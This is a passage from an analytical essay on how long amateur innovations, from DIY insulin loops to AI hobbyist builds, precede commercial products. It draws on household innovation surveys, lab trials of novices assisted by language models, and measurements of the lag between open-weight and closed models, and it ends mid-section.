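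Lewis and Leibrand's work is better documented because they chose to publish it, but they may not have been the first users to build an artificial pancreas. Bryan Mazlish, a programmer in finance whose wife and son both have type 1 diabetes, had privately built one for them. Discover's *Artificial Pancreas Makers Race to Market* recounts rumours of a father who would not talk about his son's device until he could distribute it ethically. In November 2014 Mazlish co-founded a company that was soon renamed Bigfoot Biomedical, after a magazine's nickname for him.

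Their early work caught the attention of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. WNYC's *The Robot Vacuum Ate My Pancreas* reports that the agency strongly encouraged the couple not to distribute the devices or the code. They published the design anyway in February 2015, under the name OpenAPS, because they felt morally obliged to share it. According to the project's announcement, titled *OpenAPS*, the aim was to get the technology to more people sooner than if they waited for clinical trials, FDA approval and a commercial launch.

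The design for home-built insulin loops spread slowly, even though it was free. OpenAPS (2016) counted 22 people using them at the end of 2015 and 53 by late April 2016. A separate iPhone app called Loop appeared in 2015, and others followed. About 1,500 people were using the three main systems in 2019, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, and *New closed-loop insulin systems* puts later use at several thousand. Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023), in *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop*, list the obstacles as hard-to-get parts, a lack of IT knowledge and the fear of losing a doctor's support. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* notes that professional groups did advise health workers against recommending home-built systems, and that the FDA warned against unauthorized devices after a patient suffered an accidental insulin overdose.

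The FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial hybrid closed-loop system, in September 2016, and it went on sale in 2017. Lewis and Leibrand were ahead of its approval by about 21 months and its sale by about two and a half years.

Regulatory approval accounted for most of that interval. By late 2014, Discover reports, dozens of randomized trials had already shown that closed-loop systems worked, yet no approved device was in sight. Researchers had built these systems before amateurs did, though amateurs were the first to use one in daily life outside a trial. An informed observer would also have learned little from the home builds about when a commercial product would arrive. TuDiabetes' *Live interview with Dana Lewis, creator of Do-It-Yourself Pancreas System (#DIYPS)* describes OpenAPS as filling the gap until a commercial system arrived, which was forecast for 2017 or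 2018. That forecast was right, and it was based on knowledge of what firms and regulators were already doing.

The user-founded firms took longer than Medtronic. Bigfoot hoped to release its device by 2018, according to Fierce Biotech's *Do-it-yourself movement notches win, partners with Dexcom in quest for artificial pancreas*. Edward Damiano, whose son has diabetes, co-founded Beta Bionics in 2015. Its device won approval in May 2023, according to Scientific American's *Edward Damiano's Bold Bet on a Bionic Cure*.

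A user-built design can also go through approval itself. Tidepool, a non-profit organisation founded by the father of a child with diabetes, began work in 2018 on a version of Loop that people could download from Apple's App Store. The FDA cleared it in January 2023, more than seven years after the amateur version appeared. Downey and colleagues explain that Tidepool had to show its app was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which was possible only because Tandem, a pump company, had already taken a similar program through a more demanding procedure. Tidepool also had to submit clinical evidence, which came from a study that followed people using the app. The FDA clears pumps to work with named partners, and in November 2023 no pump on the market was cleared to work with Tidepool Loop.

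Rules also differ from place to place, so the same design can have several lead times. Two commercial rivals won European approval in 2018 and 2020. Downey and colleagues think newer European rules would probably put Tidepool Loop in the highest risk class. They also think its developer would need a contract giving it access to a rival's technical files in order to rely on that rival's data.

Users are now ahead again, and their lead is still growing because no firm has followed yet. Some home-built systems can cope with meals that the wearer does not announce. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reports that no commercial system has clearance for this. Lewis co-wrote the paper, but there is also trial evidence. In preliminary results, people who stopped announcing meals for 12 weeks kept their glucose in the target range 66% of the time, compared with 69% for those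 who kept announcing them, a difference within the trial's preset margin.

Firms can sell versions of many home-built AI systems without approval, so two and a half years is not a sensible estimate for those systems. The pancreas case is a better guide to AI that diagnoses or treats patients.

### Products that firms built first

In the banking study, banks were the first to develop a service when customers lacked access to an essential part of it. Dynamic passwords, which change with each use, have to run on the bank's own computers. Customers already had the computers and internet connections they needed for online banking, but only a bank could build the bank's side of the system. The automated clearing house, which settles payments between banks, needed a group of banks to agree on common standards. Oliveira and von Hippel conclude that customers could not have developed any of these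 services alone, even if they had wanted to.

Once online banking existed, however, users quickly extended it. When mobile phones could open web pages, customers began using them to reach bank sites designed for computer screens. This was awkward, so banks made pages that fitted a phone. Firms built the core product, users were the first to combine it with something else, and firms then sold the combination. This is probably a closer parallel to language models than either the kayak or the home-built pancreas.

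### What a history of successes leaves out

The dates from these cases can be set side by side, though some are only limits.

| Product | First working user version | First small-scale seller | First product from an established firm | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitewater kayak | By 1956 | Before 1973 | 1973 | At least 17 years |
| Rodeo kayak | 1968–70 | Early 1970s | Mid-1970s | About 4–8 years |
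| Squirt boat and its plastic successors | 1980 | 1980s | About 2000 | About 20 years |
| Bank statement covering several accounts | By 1963 (on paper) | None recorded | 1975 or later | At least 12 years |
| Closed-loop insulin system | By December 2014 | None before 2017 | 2017 | About 2.5 years |

Every history here starts from a product that eventually sold. *The commercialization of user innovations* (2006), which the kayak studies build on, traced 16 cases of users who had commercialized their own designs or helped to do so. This kind of sample excludes users whose designs were never commercialized.

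The studies measure the share of products that began with users, but a forecaster needs the share of amateur builds that lead to products. Suppose that amateurs build 1,000 things, firms launch 100 products, and 85 of the products follow an amateur build. Then 85% of products began with users, but only 8.5% of the amateur builds led to a product. If amateurs had built 10,000 things, the first figure would still be 85% and the second would be under 1%. For kayaking, Hienerth and colleagues made a rare estimate of what all innovating users had spent, including on failures. It came to about $60 million between 2000 and 2010, and none of the results made the experts' list. Von Hippel accepts that most user-made products are probably of minor significance, but adds that the same is true of innovations from any source. Household surveys, which begin with the people who build, also find that few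 designs spread. A proper test would list amateur builds before anyone knew which would succeed, then track them all.

Many of the users in this literature are not amateurs. Of the 47 banking services, 22 are for companies. Researchers often cite the banking work alongside older studies of oil refining and chemical processes, which concern firms that improved their own plants. Like the study of house panels, these cases are weak evidence of what amateurs can do.

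The dates depend on who kept records. The magazines the kayak researchers used go back only to 1955, so a hull that first appears in a 1956 issue could be several years older. Two of the four experts who settled the kayak list had their own products on it, and three of the four innovations credited to producers after 2000 came from the companies of one of them, Eric Jackson. In the insulin case, the home system that probably worked first belonged to Mazlish, who kept quiet about it. If he had not started a company, Lewis and Leibrand would be on record as the first, and the lead time would look more certain than it is.

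## Surveys of household innovators

National surveys of household innovators avoid the bias in product histories by asking a sample of adults from the general population what they have made recently and what became of it. An abandoned gadget therefore counts as much as one that later sold.

### What the surveys count

*Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers, 2010) describes the first of these surveys, in which interviewers telephoned 1,173 UK adults. Of these, 365 (31%) said they had created or modified software or a physical product for their own use in the past three years.

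Most of these claims failed the screening. Interviewers asked whether people knew of an equivalent product they could have bought, and whether they had made the item as part of their job. The 199 people who answered yes to either question were ruled out. Two researchers then read the remaining descriptions and dropped 62 more, including one from a person who had only installed a manufacturer's software upgrade. The 104 people left included someone who had built a jig for painting arrows and someone who had put a hook on a fishing rod to trim treetops. After weighting the sample to match the population, von Hippel and colleagues estimated that 6.1% of UK adults had innovated, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.7% to 7.5%.

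Of the 365 claims, 163 (45%) failed at least partly because the person knew of an equivalent on the market. *How User-Innovators Pave the Way for a Sustainable Energy Future* (2018) reports the same proportion from a German survey that used similar questions. The survey covered 1,260 subscribers to an energy-saving newsletter, and 145 of the 319 who claimed an innovation had copied something already on sale. The true share is probably higher, since respondents can report only products they have heard of. It is therefore worth checking first whether a firm already sells the same thing as an impressive amateur build.

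After screening, 116 of the German respondents (9.2%) remained. Their projects are closer to hobbyist integration than a treetop trimmer is. Some had built a dashboard to control electric car charging or their own interfaces to connect proprietary components.

*Household Innovation, R&D, and New Measures of Intangible Capital* (Sichel and von Hippel, 2019) lists the results of ten national surveys. In the first six, the share of adults who had innovated was 1.5% in South Korea, 3.7% in Japan, 5.2% in the United States, 5.4% in Finland, 5.6% in Canada and 6.1% in the UK. Later surveys found 1.5% in China, 3.0% in the United Arab Emirates, 7.3% in Sweden and 9.6% in Russia. All ten defined an innovation as a new or modified product, made for personal or family use, that works better in some way than what is on the market. The surveys used different methods, such as telephone interviews in the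 UK and online responses in South Korea, so I would not read much into the gap between any two countries.

The definition leaves out services and processes because people tend not to recall them in questionnaires. A program that sorts a family's bills would count, but a new routine for sorting them with a chatbot probably would not. Software made up only 14% of the UK innovations and 6% of the Finnish ones, so the surveys mostly cover tools, household fittings and sports equipment.

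Technical training makes a large difference. In the UK, 12.0% of people with a technical education had innovated, compared with 4.7% of everyone else.

### Motives and protection

The Finnish survey has the most detail on why people build and what happens afterwards. *Consumer Innovation in Finland* (Kuusisto, de Jong and colleagues, 2013) asked 176 innovators to divide 100 points among their motives. On average they gave 51 to personal need, 20 to enjoyment, 13 to helping others, 12 to learning and 3 to making money. Half had spent no more than three hours and €5 on their latest project. The averages were 21 hours and €207, because a few people spent far more.

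These 176 people had built mainly for their own use, so the figures understate how many household innovators hope to sell. The researchers also grouped a wider sample of 408 Finnish innovators by motive. Only 9% fell into a group motivated mainly by selling, and even they gave that motive 37 of their 100 points.

Few household innovators try to stop others from copying their designs. In Finland, 4.7% had protected their design in any way, including by a confidentiality agreement. The figure was 1.9% in the UK, 8.8% in the United States and zero in Japan. When Kuusisto and colleagues asked the Finnish innovators whether they would give their design away, 44% said they would give it to anyone and another 40% to selected people.

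### How far the designs spread

Despite their willingness to share, only 26.7% of the Finnish innovators had made any effort to tell others about their design. Of those 48 people, 69% had shown it to friends or relatives, 26% had posted it on the web, 24% had shown it to a business and 7% had written a manual. On these figures, only about 7% of all the designs (0.267 × 0.26) appeared online, so about 93% would have no forum post from which to date them.

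*Market failure in the diffusion of consumer-developed innovations* (de Jong, von Hippel and colleagues, 2015) uses the survey to examine whether the better designs spread further. It sorts the 176 designs by how useful their makers thought they would be to other people. The table combines these results with those of Kuusisto and colleagues.

| Useful to others, in the maker's view | Share of designs | Maker showed it to other people | Maker showed it to a firm | Other people adopted it | An existing producer adopted it | Maker started a business |
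|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To many | 17% | 23% | 19% | 12% | 15% | 7% |
| To some | 44% | 21% | 6% | 19% | 7% | 1% |
| To nobody | 39% | 12% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| All designs | 100% | 18% | 6% | 16% | 6% | 2% |

De Jong and colleagues found no significant relationship between how useful makers thought their designs would be to others and whether other people adopted them, or how much effort the makers put into showing them to others. This fits the theory that makers gain nothing from strangers' use of a free design. Usefulness was related to commercial diffusion, where makers can hope to be paid. A design's popularity among the maker's friends is therefore poor evidence that it will become a product.

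The makers rated their own designs and may have scored them too highly. De Jong and colleagues had three people independently score the written descriptions, and those scores correlated only moderately with the makers' ratings (0.37). The top row covers only 30 designs, so its 15% is four or five cases.

### Why firms pass on more designs

Producers adopt users' designs much more often when the user is a company. *Transfers of user process innovations to process equipment producers* (de Jong and von Hippel, 2009) surveyed 498 small and medium-sized high-technology firms in the Netherlands, 54% of which had developed or modified process equipment or software for their own use. Commercial producers had taken up 25% of the innovations in the sample, more than four times the Finnish household rate, although many of the Dutch firms received no direct payment either.

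Several differences probably account for the gap. A firm that modifies its equipment usually already deals with a supplier, and that supplier has other customers in the same trade with similar problems. A household innovator who has found a better way to spray foam into a small space has no such contact and may not know whether anyone else has the problem. The firms also spent significant sums on their projects, which suggests the problems were worth solving, whereas a producer has little reason to look for a household fix that cost €5.

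The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to hobbyists. It may apply to AI tools that employees build for their company, but household surveys exclude anything people make as part of their job.

### The base rate

Of every 100 designs in the Finnish survey:

- about 16 reached at least one other person who used them without buying them;
- 5 or 6 reached an existing producer, which adopted them;
- about 2 became the basis of a new business;
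- 81 spread to nobody.

The first three groups overlap, since one design can spread in several ways. The producer figure is 5.5%, or about ten of 176 designs. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 10%.

Finland has one of the highest shares of designs that spread at all. In surveys that asked whether other people or firms had adopted the design, the share adopted was 18.8% in Finland, 17.1% in the UK, 6.1% in the United States and 5.0% in Japan. Von Hippel and colleagues note that even a single neighbour's use would count in the UK figure.

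The Finnish sample probably makes the rate look too high, because only 993 of the 2,048 respondents came from a random sample of the population. The researchers recruited the other 1,055 through trade unions and an inventors' federation to find more innovators, and most of the 176 designs came from this group. De Jong and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups on the main variables, but members of inventors' clubs are probably more likely than other people to know a manufacturer.

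Other features of the survey lower the measured rate. It covers designs from the previous three years, and firms in the product histories usually took longer than that to follow, so some of the 81 designs that had spread to nobody will have spread later. Among the makers of those 81, 12% intended to get a producer to adopt the design. If all of them succeeded, about 10 more designs would reach a producer, for a total of roughly 15 in 100. Few such plans succeed, so I would treat 15 as a ceiling for direct adoption.

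The Finnish question covers only adoption of the maker's own design, as far as the maker knows, so it also misses firms that develop the same thing independently, although their products would end the lead time too. If the question is whether any firm will sell something similar, 5.5% is a minimum, and no survey here shows how much higher the true figure is.

### What one striking build is worth

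Suppose a forecaster sees an impressive amateur build and wants to know how likely a producer is to adopt it. The Finnish rate of 5.5% gives starting odds of about 1 to 17. If builds this impressive were four times as common among designs that producers adopt as among the rest, a figure invented for illustration, the odds would rise to 4 to 17, a probability of about 19%. They would have to be about 17 times as common to bring the probability to 50%.

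Forecasters usually hear about builds that have already spread to other people, which should slightly raise the estimated chance that producers adopt them. In the Finnish data, other people adopted 15.7% of designs, producers adopted 5.5%, and one or both adopted 18.8%, so both adopted 2.4% (15.7 + 5.5 − 18.8). Producers adopted roughly 15% of the designs that had already spread between people and 4% of those that had not. But the 2.4% is only about four designs, and the correlation that de Jong and colleagues report between the two kinds of spread is weak enough to be due to chance.

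Belonging to a community may matter more. De Jong and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which other people adopted 48.5% of the designs by innovators who belonged to a community that shared their interest, compared with 13.3% for other innovators. Hobbyists who post on AI forums such as r/LocalLLaMA are more like the community members, so other hobbyists may well adopt about half of their builds. The Japanese figure does not measure adoption by producers.

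Amateurs as a group can be a steady source of products even if few of their designs go on sale and any single build is a weak sign of a coming product. De Jong and colleagues estimate that Finland has about 173,000 household innovators. If each produced one design in a three-year period and 6% of those went on sale, the country would gain about 10,400 user-developed products and improvements every three years.

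AI coding tools could further lower the share of designs that producers adopt, even if the number adopted stays the same or grows. In Finland, 39 of every 100 designs were useful only to their makers, and producers adopted none of them. If easier building tripled that group and left the other 61 designs unchanged, there would be 178 designs. The same five or six would reach a producer, so the rate would fall from 5.5% to about 3%. However, software is much easier to copy than a foldaway bathtub, which would tend to raise the rate.

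### Surveys of people who build with AI

Four US surveys from 2026 come closest to covering amateur building with AI, but none measures how many people build with AI in their own time or how often others adopt what they make.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February about their use of chatbots. About four in ten used them to search for information, and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. Smaller groups used them for entertainment, images or medical advice. These are all uses of a finished product. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 adult citizens in April, includes help with coding, but that category covers both professional work and hobby projects.

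Zapier (2026), which sells automation software, commissioned a survey of 818 US workers who had used AI coding tools in the previous year to make a working tool or application for work. About a third did not have a technical background, which suggests that the skill barrier is falling. But the survey cannot show how common it is to build such tools, because it included only people who had done so. The household surveys would have excluded all of these tools because they were made as part of a job.

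All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans have an idea for an app, tool or website that they want to build, and that 80% would build it if they did not need to know how to code. These figures come from a consumer website's promotional article and measure only what people want to build. In the earlier national survey, just 5.2% of US adults had made any new product, so few of these ideas are likely to have become working builds.

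For now, the best available base rate for AI hobbyists is the Finnish one, and only about 11 of its 176 designs were software.

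## Experiments with lead users and with novices using AI

The Finnish rate covers all household innovators together. Lead-user theory implies that those who are ahead of a trend and have much to gain should far more often produce designs that others want. Eric von Hippel and several co-authors have tested this by comparing lead users' ideas with ideas from ordinary market research. Since 2025, other researchers have given AI models to novices and counted how many complete a task, to study how readily a skill passes to untrained people.

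### Whether other people want what lead users want

Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, ran the first test, on software for designing circuit boards. They identified lead users, drew up product concepts from what those users needed and had already tried, and showed the concepts to a representative sample of people who used such software. The sample strongly preferred the lead users' concepts.

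In 1996 von Hippel and William Riggs did the same for banking from home. Their lead users had already found their own electronic ways to manage their money, and seem to have come from the survey of telecoms engineers that Oliveira and von Hippel cite. These users wanted to enter a planned payment straight away and have the bank pay it on a date they chose, keep the records and show what the balance would be if everything went to plan. MIT News' *Home bankers prefer ideas of 'lead users,' research shows* reports that 69% of survey respondents preferred the lead users' ideas to services that a bank in the north-eastern United States had already tested and found popular, while 14% preferred the bank's. According to the working paper, 17% rated the two equal. MIT News gives 19%, which would bring the total to 102%.

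The margin is large, but some banks already offered most of the services in the other option. Respondents were choosing between something new and something fairly familiar, and they gave up nothing by choosing.

Lilien, von Hippel and colleagues (2002) compared projects at the manufacturer 3M, where some teams had adopted a lead-user method while others kept to their usual ways of finding ideas. Forecast fifth-year sales averaged $146 million for the 5 funded ideas from lead-user projects and $18 million for the 42 from ordinary ones. These were 3M's own forecasts, which the researchers reduced to allow for the usual over-optimism, and the company had not assigned teams to methods at random. Each funded lead-user project was also meant to start a new product line, so some of the eightfold gap reflects those teams' more ambitious goals.

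*Finding commercially attractive user innovations* (Franke, von Hippel and Schreier, 2005) tested lead-user theory on individual kite surfers. It related how strongly they showed the two lead-user traits, expecting a large benefit from innovating and being ahead of the trend, to how commercially attractive their equipment modifications were. The results supported the theory. Kite surfers who expected to gain a lot were more likely to innovate, while being ahead of the trend was associated with designs of wider appeal. Someone with a strong need that few others share is therefore just as likely to innovate, but the design may be of no use to anyone else.

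These tests support the claim that lead users' ideas appeal to other people, but von Hippel, whose theory they tested, co-wrote all four. They measured stated preferences, forecasts and ratings of commercial promise, which are easier to collect than sales data but less reliable. None of them shows when a product will arrive or which trends are real.

Using the home-banking result, about five to one, in the odds calculation for a single striking build would be a mistake. The survey measured which of two descriptions people liked better, but the calculation depends on how much more often lead users' designs reach the market than other people's designs do.

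### Active Site's laboratory trial

A lead user who gets something working usually has skills that most people lack. The largest trial so far of novices doing physical work with a language model tested whether AI can supply those skills. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked through a set of tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

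Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructor and no written procedure. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and a further step open only to those who had succeeded at growing cells.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it was with the internet alone.

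The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need around 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task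 about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while the 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. The virologists overestimated both how many novices would succeed unaided and how much a model would help, which is a reason to be careful with experts' impressions of what amateurs will soon do.

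### Hands-on knowledge and bad advice

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera describes it as muscle memory and sense memory, which laboratory workers pick up from mentors. A cook learns how dough should feel in the same way. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs points out that even written procedures need changes from one laboratory to another, because equipment, supplies and even the water differ. The article disputes the claim that step-by-step help from AI removes this barrier.

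Revill and Jefferson argue, however, that information technology has already reduced parts of this barrier. Video is an obvious way for this to happen, since it can show what written instructions leave out, and both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. More than half of the novices without AI also taught themselves to grow cells, a task experts had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

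The DNA task went worse, and much of the trouble was in planning rather than manual work. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right parts from a supplied list and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, but many of them had asked for several sets, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

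The recount divides the 77 people like this:

| What happened in the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Never asked for materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong parts or the wrong method in their last attempt | 31 |
| Chose correctly but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 12 of 56 (21%) on the original count. The new figure is probably somewhat high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. But the models often gave wrong advice at this stage, so the trial's poor results are weaker evidence than they first seemed that manual skill is a barrier.

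The table also allows a rough estimate of how much better advice could help. If the 31 people who chose wrongly had chosen correctly, and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 more would have finished the task, raising the total from 12 people (16%) to about 25 (32%). So perfect advice on the computer part might have doubled the success rate. A larger gain would require help at the bench, or a way to get the 17 people who never asked for materials to start.

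### Written answers and practical results

On written problems, AI helps novices much more. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog critique of the study, points out that accuracy started low, rising from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

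The models often scored higher alone than the novices who were using them. The gap was larger in a study of medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some had a language model to help, and the rest used whatever source they liked. When the researchers tested the models directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without a model. The models were from 2024, but a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily have closed the gap, because it arose in the interaction between the models and their users.

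Written test questions use an expert's vocabulary and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice using AI has to notice which facts matter, ask about them, and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference partly explains why strong test scores did not carry over to the laboratory, and that four hours of training in using AI may not have been enough. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph is an easy way to ask whether something looks right. Heavier use of the models was not associated with more success in the cell-growing task.

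In practical work, the person has to carry out the model's advice, and the model has only their report of what happened. This adds a difficulty that better questions won't remove. If someone describes a failed step wrongly, the next piece of advice will address a problem they don't have.

### What newer models change

In a commentary published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's researchers noted that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. At that pace, every laboratory trial will describe models that people have already stopped using. The researcher proposed running such trials about twice a year, and warned that they may understate what AI can do outside the trial, since users take time to learn and other people take months to build useful tools around a model.

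The trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones are far stronger. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with badly written questions, which matters a lot for novices. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with these newer models. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted a 7% success rate for the AI group if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Both forecasts now look too low because they predate the reanalysis, which showed how many failures came from advice that has since improved.

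*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) consists of 20 tasks built from the records of real experiments for the start-up Gamow Labs. In each task, an AI agent sees what the researchers knew at the time and decides what to do next, and its answer is scored against the laboratory's actual decision. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next step, although a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. Choosing the next step is close to what a novice needs from a model after something has gone wrong.

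OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) gives a reason older tests missed this weakness. They relied on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while ordinary laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous images. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that professional researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

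### Software and physical skill

The gap between what a model can do alone and what a hobbyist can do with it matters differently in software than in physical work. A hobbyist connecting programs can hand most of the job to an agent, which writes the code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, often within seconds. Much less then depends on how well the person asks questions, so the model's own ability better predicts what the amateur can build. Anyone can then make an exact copy of the working program.

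Someone working with their hands can't delegate in this way. An attempt may take days, the result may be hard to interpret, and the person who succeeds can share a description but not the skill. A better model can help software hobbyists within days of its release, but it helps people doing physical work only to the extent that bad advice was holding them back.

Lead times should therefore also differ. For a build made entirely of software, the date when a model can do the task alone is a reasonable early marker of when amateurs will have it working, and unskilled people may follow soon afterwards. For a build that needs manual skill, a model's high score on written questions is weak evidence of the date. A trial with current models, or a count of amateurs who have completed the build, would be better evidence.

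Novices can still fail in software, mostly because they do not notice faults. A family will find out if its software assistant forgets a dentist's appointment, but it may never learn that the assistant has been passing its emails to a stranger. Bean and colleagues' participants similarly could not easily tell a good medical answer from a bad one. A program that runs is therefore weaker evidence of a dependable capability than a device that has worked in daily use for months.

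Many builds fall between the two kinds, and their speed depends partly on how much of the physical work someone else has already done. People who built insulin systems at home, for example, bought the glucose monitor and the pump, so most of the remaining work was software. If a firm begins to sell a difficult physical step as a kit, a finished device or a service, the rest of the build can go as quickly as a software project. Forecasters should therefore watch for such products as closely as for new models.

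## Measurements of open models and the people who run them at home

Often the only thing a hobbyist's software project still needs is a good enough model. Hobbyists who use models through an API can switch to a new closed model on the day of its release, but those who want their own copy have to wait until an open-weight model is as good. Most estimates of this wait, called the open-weight lag, from 2026 are between three and seven months.

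### How the lag is computed

The simplest version of the calculation uses only scores and release dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and counted the days between the two releases.

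On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

The measured lag therefore depends on the date of measurement. Suppose that a new leading open model comes out every 90 days and that each is 65 days behind on release. The lag would swing between 65 and 155 days and average 110. Raschka gives release-day lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model. The release-day lag is more useful to a hobbyist who wants a particular capability, because it is how long that person had to wait.

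Measuring the lag in days also leaves out how far apart the scores are. If a closed model gained 100 points in one release, an open model that later made up 10 of them would have the same lag as one that made up 99, because closed models first passed both scores on the same day. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi. Raschka points out that closed labs may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

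### Why estimates differ

Epoch AI used a more elaborate method to reach its average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the two models as level if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the comparisons. This rule favors open models, and when the researchers instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months.

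Both figures may still be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared the two kinds of test and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because people who run private tests often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host may run a model less well than its developer does.

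Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a measure closer to what an agent needs, based on METR's data on how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. On this measure, open models trail closed models by about 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

Estimates for hacking skills are less consistent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks the model matched closed models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks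 than short tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI's internal tests had put the gap between open and closed models at 6 to 10 months.

In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the same model matched a closed model from February 2026 on hacking and one from December 2025 overall. Epoch AI found the opposite, a longer lag in hacking (6 to 7 months in October 2026) than in general ability. The organisations' different tests may fully explain the disagreement. Or open models may have been slower to catch up since April 2026, when two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded.

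| Source | What it measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January–May 2026 (average) | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | June 2026 model | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | June 2026 model | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | June 2026 model | 4 to 7 months |
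| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### A forecast that the gap would close

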